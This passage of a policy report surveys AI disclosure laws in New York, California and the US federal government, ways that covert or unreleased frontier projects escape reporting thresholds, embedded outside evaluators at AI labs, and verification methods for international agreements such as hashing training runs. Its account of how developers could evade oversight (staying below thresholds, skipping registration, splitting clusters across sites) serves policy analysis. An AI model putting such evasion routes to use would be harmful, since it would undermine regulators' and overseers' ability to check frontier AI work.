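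New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies much of California's law, including the quarterly summaries. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. It also requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew every two years. Officials will be able to see from the register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have. The law doesn't cover a model developed and used entirely outside the state.

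Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as intended to trust companies to manage the risks they understand best, while giving the state power to check their claims. So far, the approach has relied more on trust than on checking. The paper recommends better outside evaluation, fuller incident reports and preparation for AI systems that automate AI research.

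### Federal rules in the United States

For about 15 months, a federal rule required companies to report some AI training to the government, whether or not they released the model. President Biden's October 2023 order applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model, who held its weights and how it had performed in safety tests.

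The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second. At an H100's rated speed, that is:

10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 chips

A hidden project with 100,000 H100s at one site would have been right at the reporting threshold, and a project that split them between two distant sites might not have had to report either site. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

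Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, asked a group led by the National Security Agency to design a way for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House said it would keep the framework secret. She accepts that the government needs to hide its testing methods, but thinks it should publish the thresholds that trigger a review. The government has long published such thresholds for encryption exports, so companies can look up which key lengths require a licence.

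The programme is officially voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author worked in the Trump White House, argues that in practice companies need approval to release a model. Either way, a company that never plans to release its model has no release date to count back 30 days from.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, has a similar weakness. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could ignore the rules for years and get caught only if a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the model.

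Several proposals for a new federal law have appeared since October 2026. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would address internal deployment directly. On 2 December, Axios reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had called for limits on frontier AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) relays that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves.

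There is some evidence for his suspicion. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. The bill would remove most of the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and could be stricter, but Wiblin's account of the draft suggests that the federal government would find it very hard to stop a dangerous training run.

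The November elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might attract enough Republicans to override a veto, though he admits that the evidence for such majorities is unclear.

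### Who escapes the rules

The table compares the main rules with the kinds of secrecy they might reach:

| Rule | Unpublished research | Unreleased models at known companies | Covert projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Regulators can request some documents | Probably covered if used in the EU, but with little detail before release | Covered on paper, unless military or purely scientific |
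| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Some protection for employees who report them |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not covered | The same kind of summaries | Large developers must register, but a covert one could simply not do so |
| US order of 2023, revoked | Not covered | Training plans and test results | Owners of very large clusters had to report them |
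| US order of 2026 | Not covered | Up to 30 days of access before release | Not covered |

A developer breaks the law if it doesn't report a covert project that meets a legal threshold, but a regulator can't enforce that duty until it finds the project through leaks, chip records or the other methods in the earlier section on traces.

Many projects could also legally stay below the thresholds. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A group with 10,000 H100s would have to train one model for more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. The thresholds apply to the training of a single model, so the group could run any number of smaller experiments without reaching them.

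A fixed threshold also covers less each year. If the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, which is well below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

The revenue test in California and New York also leaves out developers that have nothing on sale. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, build a single product in secret and sell nothing until it was finished. With no revenue, it wouldn't be a "large frontier developer" and wouldn't have to submit quarterly summaries, however powerful its model. In California it would still have to report critical incidents once it had trained a model above the threshold. Legislators presumably wanted to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of a company's size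 if it plans to release nothing.

Government projects are the easiest to keep outside disclosure rules. The EU exempts military systems, and American states generally can't regulate what the federal government does. The Chinese government has no reason to disclose its own projects to California or the EU.

If a secret team were inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the law would cover its models, and the company would break the law by leaving them out of its summaries. But the employees who write those summaries might not know the team exists.

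### What a company can reveal safely

METR accepts that transparency can make a model less secure. Hiding a model's existence gives it some protection, because thieves may not look for a model they don't know about. METR compares the problem with software flaws, where responsible disclosure allows a delay between finding a flaw and announcing it. A company could likewise wait before describing a dangerous ability, as long as it had already published its rules for such delays.

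Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing all its safety work. Some of the information could help people with bad intentions, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These concerns are reasonable, but a company can also use them as an excuse to hide embarrassing information.

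The information governments need most may reveal little about methods. CSET's *beyond corporate promises* lists how companies intend their models to behave and how well the models match those intentions. Apollo suggests telling selected officials about smaller abilities that tend to come before dangerous ones. An official could learn that a model can now carry out some steps of a cyberattack without learning how the company trained it.

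### Evaluators inside the companies

Another way to limit the risk is to let a few outsiders see a lot and publish only their conclusions. METR tried this in early 2026, working with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on a study of how they used unreleased models internally (Wiblin, 2026). Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks to test its safeguards. METR published a report in May and planned to repeat the exercise later in the year with any willing company.

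In September, after Amodei called for the industry to pace its development, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The same month, they and Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, agreeing to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't use it to force a laboratory to grant access.

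The terms differ a lot:

| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each; code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions that they couldn't disclose on their own |
| METR at Anthropic, by 15 October | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Its own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
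| Apollo at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six weeks; selected models and tests of how they behave | Findings on released models, but no results on internal-only ones |

Anthropic's programme has started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team has office space and company computers, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR can therefore investigate an unreleased model while some of the research behind it stays secret. It can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which would make it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing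 result by calling it a trade secret.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one of the company's risk reports, still needs permission to publish. Anthropic also decides how much access each evaluator gets.

The July pilot at OpenAI came before the September promises and was more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators used computers that never left the building. AI companies fear that evaluators could take their secrets to a rival.

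OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November, but these fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a serious conversation, so an employee with something to reveal would probably hesitate to make contact.

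OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The company also lets evaluators ask to speak to other employees. Apollo hadn't given a start date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but notes that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired think the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may resent their former employer, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew how such access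 works in practice.

Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't examine is valuable, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls it an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, readers of a report that lists no problems can't tell whether the evaluators found none or never saw the relevant model. The ban on Transluce publishing results for internal-only models is more worrying, because outsiders know least about those models.

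### Why inspections are harder between countries

A company can let METR into its offices because METR doesn't build competing models, but a government inspecting a foreign AI project may be a direct rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a country needs enough access to be sure its rival is keeping an agreement, but the same access can reveal things that make the rival easier to attack. If every inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also reveals too much, the two sides can't agree, even if both would prefer fewer weapons.

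Suppose an AI agreement is worth six months of progress to each country. If inspectors could steal methods worth eight months while checking for violations, neither country would sign. If a different check caught violations equally well but leaked methods worth only one month, both would gain from signing.

Inspecting AI developers would probably expose more secrets than inspecting missiles did. An inspector could count missile launchers without learning how to build a missile, but an inspector checking that a company isn't training a forbidden model might want to see its code, data and experiments, which are what a rival would steal. A thief can also copy a trained model more easily than a missile.

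Existing treaty bodies can't simply take over the job of inspecting AI companies. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states but can't make an AI company hand over its test results. Governments would have to agree on new inspections and pass laws that require companies to accept them.

Supporters of privacy-preserving checks reply that inspectors don't need to see everything. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, the chips regularly record a hash of its weights, a short number that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The developer keeps a detailed record of the training. Inspectors can later pick a few short stretches of training, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check that the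 results match the recorded hashes.

The developer's data and code stay on those trusted computers, and the inspectors take away only the result of the check. They also don't have to repeat the whole run. If a developer had faked 10% of the record and inspectors tested 22 stretches at random, they would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one fake:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

The power meters that Kimpson and colleagues tested and the AI inspectors that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested would reveal even less. Each country would have to trust that its rival hadn't tampered with the chips, the meter or the AI inspector. Tampering is a smaller worry than letting foreign engineers read the code, but a rival's intelligence agency would have strong reasons to attempt it.

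These checks could show what a country does with the chips it has declared. If it has moved its training to an undeclared site, the agreement will have failed even if every hash and meter reading is accurate.
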